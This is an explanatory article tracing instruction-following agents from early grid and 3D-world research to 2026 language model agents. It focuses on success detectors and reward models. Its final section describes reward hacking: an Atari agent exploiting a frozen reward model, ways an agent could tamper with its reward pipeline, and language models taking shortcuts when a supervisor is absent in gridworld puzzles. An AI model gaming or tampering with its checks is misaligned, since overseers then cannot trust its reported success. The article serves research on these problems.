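# What early research on instruction-following agents anticipated about aligning language model agents

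## Agents that follow written instructions, before and after large language models

An instruction-following agent is a computer system that carries out instructions given in language by acting in an environment. The idea goes back at least to SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd described in 1972, which moved blocks around a simulated world in response to typed commands. Winograd had to write the meaning of every word into the program by hand. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers instead built agents from neural networks, which learned what words meant by trial and error or by copying examples. Some of these agents moved around grids of coloured squares, and others around simulated rooms or photographed houses.

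People now give most of their instructions to a different kind of system, the language model agent, which can repair software, search the web or update a customer's record. It is a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and acting again. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users and developers intend, worry about how to tell whether such an agent has finished the job, whether it has found a way to make the job merely look done, whether it followed the route the user described, and what it should do when the instruction leaves something out. Researchers who taught earlier agents simple tasks, such as walking up to a pencil, had already run into versions of all four problems. How useful their results are today depends partly on how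 similar the two kinds of system are, so this section compares an example of each.

### One episode in a simulated room

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent at the AI company DeepMind, in a simulated world that looks like a plain first-person video game. In their simplest experiment, the agent starts in a room at an equal distance from two objects, say a pencil and a fridge, and receives a one-word instruction, "pencil". At every step it also receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of whatever is in front of it. The training program gives it a reward, which is just a number, of 1 if it walks to the pencil and selects it, or −1 if it selects the fridge. The episode ends when the agent selects either object or after 300 steps without a choice. The next episode has other objects and perhaps another word. There were 59 words in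 all, for shapes, colours, patterns and comparisons such as "larger" and "darker".

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up in the same simulated world, lists eight actions, all small movements such as stepping forward or back, turning to look left or right, and sidestepping. The agent selected an object by bumping into it, which typically took around 60 actions.

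The part of the agent that chooses the next action is the policy. In the agent of Hermann and colleagues, one network turns the image into a list of numbers and a second does the same for the words. A third joins the two lists, and a fourth, which keeps a memory of the episode so far, produces a probability for each possible action. The usual notation is π(a | s): the probability of action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average, over many episodes, of

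r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + λ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and λ is a number a little below one, which makes later rewards count for less. With λ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 60 steps counts for about 0.55 at the start. This is reinforcement learning. Nobody shows the agent what to do. It tries things, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Nobody tells it that the word "pencil" has anything to do with pencils, either. It has to work that out from the ones and minus ones.

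An agent that learned from reward alone made no progress after millions of episodes. It began to improve when Hermann and colleagues added side tasks that gave it something to learn at every step, such as predicting the next image from the current image and action, or guessing the instruction word from the view.

Hermann and colleagues explain in an appendix to the paper that they set the rewards, where they could, so that an agent acting at random would earn nothing on average. In the room with two objects, an agent that ignores the word will pick the right object half the time, so its rewards of 1 and −1 cancel out. They did this to rule out "degenerate strategies", meaning ways of scoring well without learning what the words refer to. So in 2017, even in a very simple simulated world, researchers were already concerned that an agent might collect its reward without following the instruction.

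The more striking result was that the agent could follow phrases it had never met. Hermann and colleagues taught it 40 shape words, 13 colour words and most of the possible colour-shape pairs, and held back the rest. The agent might therefore know "red" and "ladder" without having met "red ladder". In the tests, both objects in the room came from the held-back pairs, so the agent could not find the answer by ruling out a familiar one. It could still follow the new phrases, and so could an agent that had trained only on pairs and had never received a colour or shape word by itself. Results on comparisons were less consistent. The agent applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours it did better than chance and still made mistakes. These are modest language skills, but they show that the agent had learned something about each word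 separately, since memorised phrases would not have helped.

The main alternative to training a policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) is behavioural cloning, which records how a person does the task and trains the policy to choose the same action in the same situation. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, compared the two in a grid world of balls, boxes, keys and doors, using a hand-written bot in place of the person. To reach 99% success at going to a named object in a single room, their agent needed roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations, or 900,000 to 1.1 million episodes of reinforcement learning. Cloning needed fewer episodes, but still far more than a person would be willing to demonstrate. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a real person could do the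 teaching.

### The program that decides when reward is due

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to determine, in each episode, whether the agent has carried out the instruction. A success detector is any program or learned model that does this, for reward or for evaluation. In the room with the pencil, detecting success is trivial because the same program places the pencil and issues the word "pencil".

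Checking whether an agent has followed an instruction gets harder once instructions have grammar. The artificial language of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues is a small subset of English, but it still allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. They wrote a program that can check all of them and called it the "verifier", the word people now use for the success detector of a language model agent. If the instruction is "go to a red door", the verifier has to accept any red door. It has to enforce the order of two commands joined by "after", but not of two joined by "and". The researchers could write such a program only because they had defined the language themselves and knew exactly what each construction meant.

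Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, described the general problem that rewarding an agent for following instructions had so far required "a full interpreter of the instruction language". If the instruction is to build an L-like shape from red blocks, the interpreter has to recognise the L in any position and orientation, even with irrelevant blue blocks present. Even small words require decisions, such as whether a block in the top right corner of a grid is "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the square immediately above, and wrote the reward for that task accordingly.

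With ordinary English, the approach is circular. To train an agent to understand the language, a designer first needs a program that understands it, including its ambiguities and omissions, and such a program would make much of the training unnecessary. Researchers could keep to toy languages or, as Bahdanau and colleagues later did, try to learn the success detector from examples.

### Language as the task and language as advice

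In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) divided the field into two kinds of task, only one of which involves following instructions. In a language-conditional task, the language is part of the problem. For example, an agent in a platform game might be directed to climb down a ladder, immediately walk right and jump to the yellow rope, and it does well by following those directions. In a language-assisted task, the text provides information that can help the agent. The same agent might have a note explaining that it should jump over rolling skulls and walk under bouncing ones. As an older example of language assistance, they cite a program that used the manual of the strategy game *Civilization II* to plan its opening moves.

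A rough way to tell an instruction from a manual is to remove the text. The program still has a game to win without its manual, though it will probably play worse. The agent in the room has no task without the word "pencil", because nothing else makes one object the right one. The success detector therefore has to take account of an instruction but can ignore a manual. The boundary is not strict, and Luketina and colleagues point out that some tasks involve both. A language model agent nearly always has both, since it receives the user's request and the web pages and files it consults as text.

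Luketina and colleagues also identified a weakness of agents at the time. An agent trained to follow "fetch a stick" could not tell that "grab a stick and come back" means the same thing, unless it had learned some English elsewhere. They hoped that language models would supply that knowledge. They imagined that an agent might eventually prompt its language model with "to open the door, I need to..." and get back "turn the handle". This is close to what happened, except that they pictured the language model as a component for the agent to consult, while today's agents use it as the policy.

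### The same parts in a language model agent

For *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built more than 4,500 tasks for training agents that work through a computer's command line. One task is based on a question about Java dates on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The agent's instruction is to fix a Java program that reads a log of ten events and writes a report of how many fell in each month. The instruction includes the file names and requires that the program run without errors and that the report contain five monthly totals, with months numbered from one.

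The program has two faults. It is written for dates in the format 03/14/2011, but the log has "Mon Mar 14 16:02:37 GMT 2011", so the program crashes at once. Once that is fixed, every event ends up one month early, because Java's calendar numbers January as month 0.

This agent sees text instead of the images the earlier agent saw. It issues a tool call, such as a command to print the source file, and its next observation is the output. In a successful run, the agent reads the code, runs it, looks at the error, corrects the date format, runs the code again, and notices that the report has a month 00. A short test program then checks, among other things, that the report has five lines, that no month is 00, that April 2011 has three events, and that the counts add up to ten. The reward is the share of tests that pass, plus a bonus if they all do. An agent that stopped after the first repair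 would still get part of the reward, because a report with every event in the wrong month still has five lines and counts that add up to ten.

| Part | Hermann and colleagues: two objects in a room | Shen and colleagues: the broken Java program |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One word, such as "pencil" | A short brief with a goal, file names and conditions |
| Observation | An image of the view ahead | The text that the last command returned |
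| Action | A movement | A tool call, such as a shell command |
| Policy | A network that starts with no knowledge of language | A language model, Qwen3-8B |
| Success detector | A program that knows which object fits the word | Tests that inspect the finished report |
| Reward | 1 or −1 | Share of tests passed, plus a bonus for all of them |

Researchers also still train policies with both reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning. Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each task. They also tried the modern form of behavioural cloning, training the smaller model to reproduce 1,112 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi-K2.5. The demonstrations in the 2018 grid world also came from a machine.

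Another of their tasks, installing and configuring a web server, shows what reinforcement learning adds. The original model's first command failed because the machine lacked `sudo`, the program that grants administrator rights. It then tried to install `sudo` with `sudo`, and ended up passing one of the eight tests. After training, the model ran its commands without `sudo`, installed the server and passed all eight tests in 15 turns. Both versions could interpret the words of the instruction from the start. This is the largest difference from the agent in the room, which spent most of its training learning what words and objects were.

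Nobody ever wrote an interpreter for English, so developers gave each task its own small success detector. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which a basic task is a file with three required entries: the tools, the instruction, and one or more evaluators whose score becomes the reward. For a software bug, the evaluator is a hidden set of tests. For a research question, a second language model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For an everyday job such as placing an order, the evaluator checks whether the order is in the shop's database.

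This frees the instruction from any fixed grammar, but it requires thousands of detectors, each of which can be wrong in its own way. In an example from Shen and colleagues, one instruction asked for a script that archives a set of projects and reports, among other things, how many it had archived. The tests required this number to appear under the exact label `archived_successfully`, which was not in the instruction. GPT-5.4 made five attempts and failed the same two tests every time. As with "above", whoever writes the detector settles a question that the instruction leaves open. Shen and colleagues found and discarded 94 tasks with design flaws, about 2% of the total.

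The two agents also differ in what they can affect. The agent in the room could move around and bump into things, but it could not alter the program that gave the reward. In the software tasks of Luo and colleagues, the hidden tests run inside the same container, or isolated workspace, that the agent has been editing.

The evaluation group METR measures what such agents can do by their 50% time horizon, which Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had improved quickly and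 become harder to measure. Progress is weaker on tasks where no program can check the result. When METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, they found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What counts as having anticipated a problem

Early research may have anticipated a problem in three ways, which are worth separating because with hindsight it is easy to find a sentence in an old paper that seems to foresee almost anything. Researchers may have named the problem, by describing it and perhaps suggesting what to do. They may have measured it, with an experiment that shows how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Or they may have found a remedy and shown that it worked. Naming a problem gives later researchers a warning, but measurements and working remedies also give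 them a result to build on.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues pass the test on how many demonstrations it takes to teach an agent, because they counted them. Hermann and colleagues saw that an agent might earn reward while ignoring the words, and they balanced the rewards to prevent it. They reported no comparison with unbalanced rewards, however, so their paper doesn't show how much the precaution helped. Luketina and colleagues correctly predicted that agents would struggle with paraphrased instructions and where the solution would come from, but their survey counts as a warning because it included no experiment on either point.

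## Learning to recognise when an instruction has been carried out

A designer who cannot write a program to check whether an agent has followed its instructions can train a model to do it instead. Bahdanau and colleagues did this with a method called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). It uses a set of instructions, each paired with a picture of a world in which the instruction has been carried out. A neural network learns from these examples to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, and its outputs become the policy's reward. A success detector that learns from examples or human judgments is usually called a reward model.

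### Training the detector and the agent together

The world is a five-by-five grid with red, blue and green blocks in three shapes. The agent can move around, pick up a block and drop it somewhere else. It has 30 steps to carry out an instruction, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. There are 990 such instructions, written in a formal notation instead of English.

The reward model takes an instruction c and a picture of the grid s, and estimates the probability D(c, s) that s is a goal state, meaning a state that satisfies the instruction. It learns from both correct and incorrect examples. The correct ones are the fixed collection of instructions and goal states. For the incorrect ones, Bahdanau and colleagues stored the states that the agent had recently passed through, each with the instruction it had at the time, and labelled all of them incorrect. Early in training, that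 label is nearly always right.

Each training batch has 256 pictures, half from each source. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following sum, its loss, as small as possible:

average of −log D(c, g) over the example goal states g
+ average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's states s

The first part shrinks as the reward model's output on the examples approaches 1, and the second part shrinks as its output on the agent's states approaches 0. Meanwhile the policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 at each step if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

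The policy and the reward model improve by training against each other. Suppose the policy earns reward by putting any red block next to the blue square. Grids like that soon fill the store of wrong answers, and the reward model has to learn what else the correct examples have in common, such as that the red block is a circle and sits on top. Bahdanau and colleagues adapted this method from an earlier form of imitation learning, in which the reward model is given an expert's actions as well as the resulting states. AGILE's reward model is given only states, so nobody has to demonstrate the task, but it could not judge an instruction about the route, such as "walk around the blue square".

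### How a good agent spoils its detector

Labelling all of the agent's stored states as wrong works badly once the agent is good at following instructions. The agent earns reward for each step it spends in a goal state, so a well-trained agent reaches one early and stays there until the episode ends. Most of the stored states are then correct, and the reward model learns to reject them.

As an illustration, suppose that an instruction has ten valid goal states, all equally common in the examples, so that each makes up 0.1 of them. Suppose also that half of the agent's stored states are one particular state out of these ten. If a state has share p among the examples and share q among the agent's states, it contributes −p log D − q log(1 − D) to the loss, which is lowest when

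D = p / (p + q)

An ideal detector would therefore give the state the agent reaches most often a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. Because this is below 0.5, the agent gets no reward even though the result is correct.

The formula also means that a goal state earns reward only while it is rarer in the agent's behaviour than in the examples. Even an agent that divided all its time equally among the ten goal states would score exactly 0.5 for each and earn nothing. The effect is weaker in a real network, which scores states by features they share rather than separately. But Bahdanau and colleagues did see performance rise and then decline.

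Their remedy is to rank the agent's states by the reward model's score before each update and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are probably successes. They call the share they keep ρ, the "anticipated negative rate". The best value was 25%, so they discard the top three quarters. In the illustration, the wrong states never occur among the examples, so an ideal detector scores them 0 and ranks the correct state above them at 0.17. Discarding the top 75% therefore removes every copy of the correct state and half of the wrong ones. The detector then gives the correct state a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0) = 1.

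With larger values of ρ, agents learned faster at first, but their performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Performance remained stable with ρ at 25%. Bahdanau and colleagues measured this problem and found a remedy that worked, at least in a grid world.

The remedy has drawbacks. If 90% of the stored states were correct, discarding three quarters would still leave more correct states than wrong ones among the negatives, so ρ has to suit the agent and the task. A small ρ also discards near misses, which are the most informative wrong answers. The filter also tends to remove wrong states that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so the model isn't trained to reject mistakes that an agent could exploit, a form of reward hacking. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task, which is easier with another way to measure success.

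### Results in the grid world

For the 990 instructions about position, the researchers had written a program that gave the true reward, for comparison. The AGILE agent reached 99.5% success, against 99.9% for the best agent trained with true reward. The true-reward agent also had a side task of predicting its rewards, similar to the one that had helped the agent in the room with the pencil. An agent trained with true reward alone learned more slowly than the AGILE agent.

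Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the learned detector trained the agent better than a perfect one because it was lenient at first. During the first 20 million steps, its rate of false positives, or rewards for states that did not satisfy the instruction, was 20% to 50%, depending on ρ. These rewards may have helped the agent start learning before the detector became stricter, but they didn't test this hypothesis separately.

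The method needs a lot of examples. The best results took more than 100,000 goal states, or over a hundred per instruction. With 8,000, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. When Bahdanau and colleagues held back a tenth of the instructions during training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. They were new combinations of familiar words, like "red ladder" in the simulated room.

A second task comes closer to the situation AGILE was meant for, because nobody wrote a reward program for it. The agent had to arrange four blocks into a shape such as a line, a circle or a "snake", in any position or orientation. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct goal states between them, of which the reward model saw 100,000. Bahdanau and colleagues looked at the final states of 200 episodes and judged 58% correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when only the four blocks were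 on the grid, but only 24% of the time when four more blocks of another colour were in the way. In those cases it tended towards the right shape but got stuck behind the extra blocks.

That description suggests that the policy was failing more than the reward model, but it is hard to be sure. Bahdanau and colleagues reported the reward model's accuracy only for the first task, where it peaked at 99.5%. They also chose which of ten trained agents to evaluate by how much reward the reward model had given each one, which is risky if the reward model has flaws. A program generated the example shapes. They point out that people could label pictures instead, but the experiment doesn't show how much work that would take.

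### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

Keeping the detector separate from the policy may also help when the world changes, because the right actions may change while the meaning of the instruction stays the same. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made every red square immovable after training. Nearly all the instructions could still be carried out, but some of the old ways of doing so no longer worked. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the detector and used it as the reward model to train the policy further in the changed world, and success rose to 69.3%. The detector was still useful for training, though the agent recovered less than half of the lost performance.

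Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, claimed that rewards learned from language transfer to new environments better than policies do. Their example is the command "go to the fruit bowl". A fruit bowl detector could serve as the reward in any house, whereas a policy needs a different route in each one.

They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. The method assumes that an expert takes a route τ with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is the total reward along the route. In each round of training, a planner with a complete map of the house computes how an agent would behave under the current reward. Training then raises the reward for actions more common in the demonstrations than in the planner's behaviour, and lowers it for actions less common.

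Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses, with commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". In houses new to the system, the learned reward led to success on 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a policy cloned from optimal behaviour and 15.1% for AGILE, which they trained by trial and error without the planner.

The comparison is uneven, though, because at test time the planner had a full map of the new house, while the cloned policy had to find its way by sight. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which had to practise in the new house without a map, the same reward produced only 8.0%, slightly less than the cloned policy. Extra hints computed from the map raised this to 14.9%. The results were low partly because an agent exploring at random almost never reached the goal, and partly because the learned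 reward was noisy. With the same hints, a detector trained directly on the true rewards reached 57.5%. The learned rewards typically erred by rewarding the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, moved on to human-written instructions, averaging 29 words, for routes through photographs of 90 real buildings. A second network in their system generates an instruction for a given path, so the agent can use the paths it explores as extra training examples.

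| Method | Fu and colleagues: new simulated houses | Zhou and Small: new photographed buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 8.5% | 30.0% |
| AGILE | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Fu and colleagues' reward, with planner and map | 36.4% | Not tried |
| Fu and colleagues' reward, with trial and error | 8.0%, after practice in the new house | 21.6%, without practice in the new building |
| Zhou and Small's method | – | 35.7% |
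| The same, after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

On the agents' first visit to a new building, both of the older reward-learning methods did worse than plain cloning. Zhou and Small's method did somewhat better, and it improved much more with practice. They let the agent explore the new buildings, generated instructions for its walks automatically, and continued training without any human instructions or demonstrations from those buildings. They updated the detector as well as the policy, so the improvement to 49.1% isn't a pure test of whether the old reward transferred. These experiments support the narrower claim that a learned reward helps in a new place if the agent can plan or practise there. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be preferable where practice would take too long or be unsafe.

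Zhou and Small also found a detector failure unrelated to the buildings. In one version of their system, the automatically written instructions appeared only among the right answers, so the detector learned to recognise those instructions and gave them high rewards whatever the agent did. Success in familiar buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%. It rose to 50.4% when the researchers included such instructions among the wrong answers too.

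### The agent alignment problem

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the division between detector and policy the basis of a research programme for alignment. It appeared in the same year as AGILE, which Jan Leike also co-authored, and most of his co-authors on the new paper were at DeepMind. They defined what they named the "agent alignment problem" with a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve from the user's feedback (the "What?") and that a policy learn how to achieve it by reinforcement learning (the "How?").

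They cite AGILE as an example of learning a reward from feedback, alongside methods that learn from human comparisons of behaviour. They also use it as evidence that retraining can sometimes restore a policy's performance after the environment changes, if the reward model is intact. They cite it again when suggesting that rewards might generalise more easily than behaviour, and list it among a few cases in which an agent trained successfully on a learned reward without gaming it.

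One of the programme's two stated assumptions is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to understand what others want, and that machine learning systems can already learn fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues compare this with a classic problem in computer science, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Nobody knows a quick method that always finds such a trip, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. If the same is true of ordinary tasks, users can train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues mention an exception for yes-or-no outcomes, which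 may be as hard to judge as to work out, although asking for an explanation can help. For outcomes too complex for a person to judge, such as a whole novel, they suggest that agents trained on simpler tasks could help with the evaluation.

Separating the two parts also makes failures easier to diagnose. A developer can test the reward model on the user's feedback to see whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, before checking how well it achieves that goal. This is useful in cases like the eight-block arrangements, where the final score depends on both the agent's goal and its skill.

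The evidence from AGILE for the first assumption is fairly thin, because intentions cover much more than goal states. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to capture everything the user would object to, including damage along the way and attempts to avoid being switched off. AGILE's detector learned to recognise "above" in a grid of 25 squares, and it was given no information about how the agent got there. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that success is not guaranteed and that the possibility of agents gaming the reward model is perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach.

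### Asking a vision-language model

AGILE's reward model had to learn every word from example pictures. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, has already learned most of the words. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), including AGILE co-author Felix Hill, made use of this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They cut recordings of agents into short clips and asked a model called Flamingo a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Flamingo's answers were little better than chance until the team trained it further on clips that people had labelled.

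Balanced accuracy averages the shares of successes and failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. In a simulated household, Flamingo scored 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks, about the same as a detector built specially for that household. On unfamiliar tasks, with new words such as "hit", Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the specialised detector to 49.9%. People would score about 88%, since they sometimes disagree with each other. Flamingo had a real advantage on unfamiliar tasks, but it was still far from understanding any instruction it might be given.

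Du and colleagues also tested Flamingo and the specially built detectors on a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. From the usual camera, the specially built detectors were more accurate on all six tasks. From a camera on the other side, their accuracy fell by between 11 and 48 percentage points, while Flamingo's fell by less than 8. Repeating the 2018 argument, Du and colleagues expected that a model of "what to do" should transfer more easily than one that also includes "how to do it", but they did not compare Flamingo with a policy.

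Robotics now has many detectors of this kind. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods, not all of which give a yes-or-no result. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that estimates how many steps remain before the robot reaches the goal. The system rewards the robot as that number falls and declares success when it is low enough. SAFE (2025) uses the internal activity of the robot's policy to warn that an attempt is about to fail.

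Some detectors learn from successful recordings alone, for example by treating later moments in a video as closer to the goal, and others ask an existing model without training it further. But a detector that learns by comparing successes with failures needs examples of failure too, and these are scarce because most collections of robot recordings consist of successes. Researchers often make failures out of the successes by playing a video backwards, cutting it off before the end, or pairing it with a different instruction. Liang and colleagues point out that each of these methods teaches the detector to recognise only one kind of failure. For example, a reversed video of a robot picking up a cup doesn't look like a robot dropping one. AGILE avoided this problem by taking its examples of failure from the agent, so they reflected the mistakes the agent was currently making. Some newer systems,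 including SAFE, also learn from a policy's own attempts, but with a label for how each one turned out. The labels keep successes from being treated as failures, but every attempt has to be labelled.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how accurately 13 detectors could tell success from failure in 2,197 robot attempts collected from 14 sources. In three quarters of the attempts, any failure had happened naturally. The best detector, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Detectors did well when they could judge success from which object had moved. When success depended on whether two parts had made contact, as in assembly work, none scored above 0.60. Models trained specially to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones, and worse than the models they had started from.

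In doubtful cases, the detectors tended to report success. Navasardyan and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not correct this bias, though cropping the video to the relevant spot helped the best detector a little. *VLAW* (2026) describes the same bias in a detector used to train a robot. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, rather than whenever it answered "yes". AGILE's threshold was 0.5. The stricter rule greatly reduced false positives, though any such rule is also liable to reject some real successes.

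The wording of the instruction can also matter. In 2019, Luketina and colleagues hoped that language models would solve agents' trouble with paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes reward models that judge the same robot movement differently when the instruction is paraphrased, so the problem is not fully solved for these detectors.

Liang and colleagues tested newer models on 1,117 videos of real robots, and the results depended heavily on what the detector was asked to judge. Given several finished attempts at the same task, the best models picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. Following an attempt as it unfolded was much harder. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments from a video, it recognised progress 92% of the time but setbacks only about 36% of the time. In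 one video, a robot putting books on a shelf knocks the shelf over. Five of nine detectors lowered their scores when it fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often, but were much worse at detecting that the robot had put an object in the wrong place. Such a movement looks like progress and is a mistake only because of what the instruction asked for. AGILE's detector had to learn the same kind of distinction to tell "above" from "below". None of the 27 detectors could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, and most of those that compared pairs of moments still reported progress when shown views with no evidence about the task.

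Imperfect detectors can still be used to train robots. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced a model that learned from successes, real failures and artificial ones, and used it to provide rewards for training a real robot arm. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Better reward models for robots*, the arm learned to place a toy on a towel with a success rate of 50% using this model's rewards, compared with 10% using rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% using rewards from a person. For opening a drawer, the rates were 80%, 45% and 90%, respectively.

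In tests by Liang and colleagues, a RoboReward model was good at identifying successful attempts but among the worst at noticing lost progress. Whether this weakness matters depends on how the detector is used. To choose among finished attempts, it only has to rank them correctly. During training, however, a policy keeps producing new behaviour for the detector to judge, and reinforcement learning will reinforce any wrong result that scores well, making it more common.

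## Agents that exploit the success detector

By 2018, two experiments had shown between them that an agent trained with a faulty success detector can either learn well or fail badly.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the early leniency of AGILE's detector had helped the agent get started. The detector also kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour, so it had a chance to correct mistakes that the agent came to rely on.

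The bad case comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018), in which agents learned to play Atari games from human guidance instead of the score. A policy first learned to imitate an expert's play. A reward model then learned from the expert's games and from human comparisons of pairs of recordings, and the policy trained on its rewards. The researchers could still use the game score to check whether the agent was improving.

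They then took their best reward model, stopped training it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's rewards kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviors that the reward model scored highly but that didn't earn points in the game.

A frozen detector doesn't always fail like this. Bahdanau and colleagues also used one to retrain their agent in a world with immovable red squares, and it helped. But that agent already followed most instructions well, and a grid of 25 cells has few unusual situations to explore. The new Atari agent started with no skill and had a whole video game in which to find the detector's mistakes. These differences probably matter, though neither experiment tested them.

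### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a detector that gives a high reward to the wrong behaviour, as the Atari agent did. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. It might corrupt the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model takes as input, the code that runs the model, or the memory that stores its output.

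A more accurate detector would, at least in principle, stop an agent from gaming it, but would not stop an agent that can overwrite the detector's output. Preventing overwriting calls for more secure software and hardware.

Leike and colleagues illustrated tampering with the game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code by making the right moves. An agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. They called such examples "somewhat contrived" and were more worried about gaming. They thought that whether tampering became a practical problem would depend on how carefully developers followed good software design.

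Their first advice against gaming was to keep training the reward model alongside the agent. If the reward model is frozen, nobody can correct a loophole after the agent finds it. With continuing feedback, the user can notice the odd behaviour and rate it poorly. This takes a lot of the user's attention, so they hoped that agents would help decide when feedback was needed. The method also works only after the agent has misbehaved.

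However, a remedy cannot simply penalise surprising behaviour, because the detector has to reject loopholes without also rejecting good ideas that nobody had thought of. Leike and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human player would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour.

### The old gridworlds with new agents

In 2017, DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles for studying such problems. In five of the nine, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and gave them to language models.

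In Boat Race, the agent should go round a track and gets a reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect this reward by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty that appears in the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. Tomato Watering is a tampering puzzle in which the agent should water plants but can use a bucket that makes them all look watered.

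| Puzzle | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |

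The first four rows are weaker evidence of reward hacking than they look, because the instructions listed the possible actions but not the goal or the rewards. A model may therefore take the short cut without any indication that it is unwanted. GPT-5-mini went back and forth between two cells in Boat Race and remarked on it, but this seems more like a failure to solve the puzzle than an exploit, because it would have collected more visible reward by racing properly, as Qwen3-235B-Thinking did.

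Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing goal was the cause by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 of the model that had worked out the goal unaided. They conclude from this gap that unclear instructions are not the main cause. But one sentence of instruction closed more than half of the original difference, and the rest may reflect a difference in skill.

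Good scores were also sometimes misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. It had mistaken the letter marking the switch-off tile for an object to collect, so it walked into the tile.

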